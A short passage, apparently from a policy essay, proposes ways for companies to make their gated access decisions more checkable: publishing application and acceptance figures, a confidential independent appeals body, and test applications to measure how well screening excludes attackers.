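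Companies could make their power over who gets access easier to check without opening the tiers to everyone. They could publish how many people and organisations apply, how many they accept, and how the results differ by country and size. An independent body could hear appeals in confidence, since telling applicants exactly why they failed would also teach attackers how to pass. It could also submit false applications to measure *a* and *q* directly, which would show whether the checks that exclude honest researchers are keeping attackers out.
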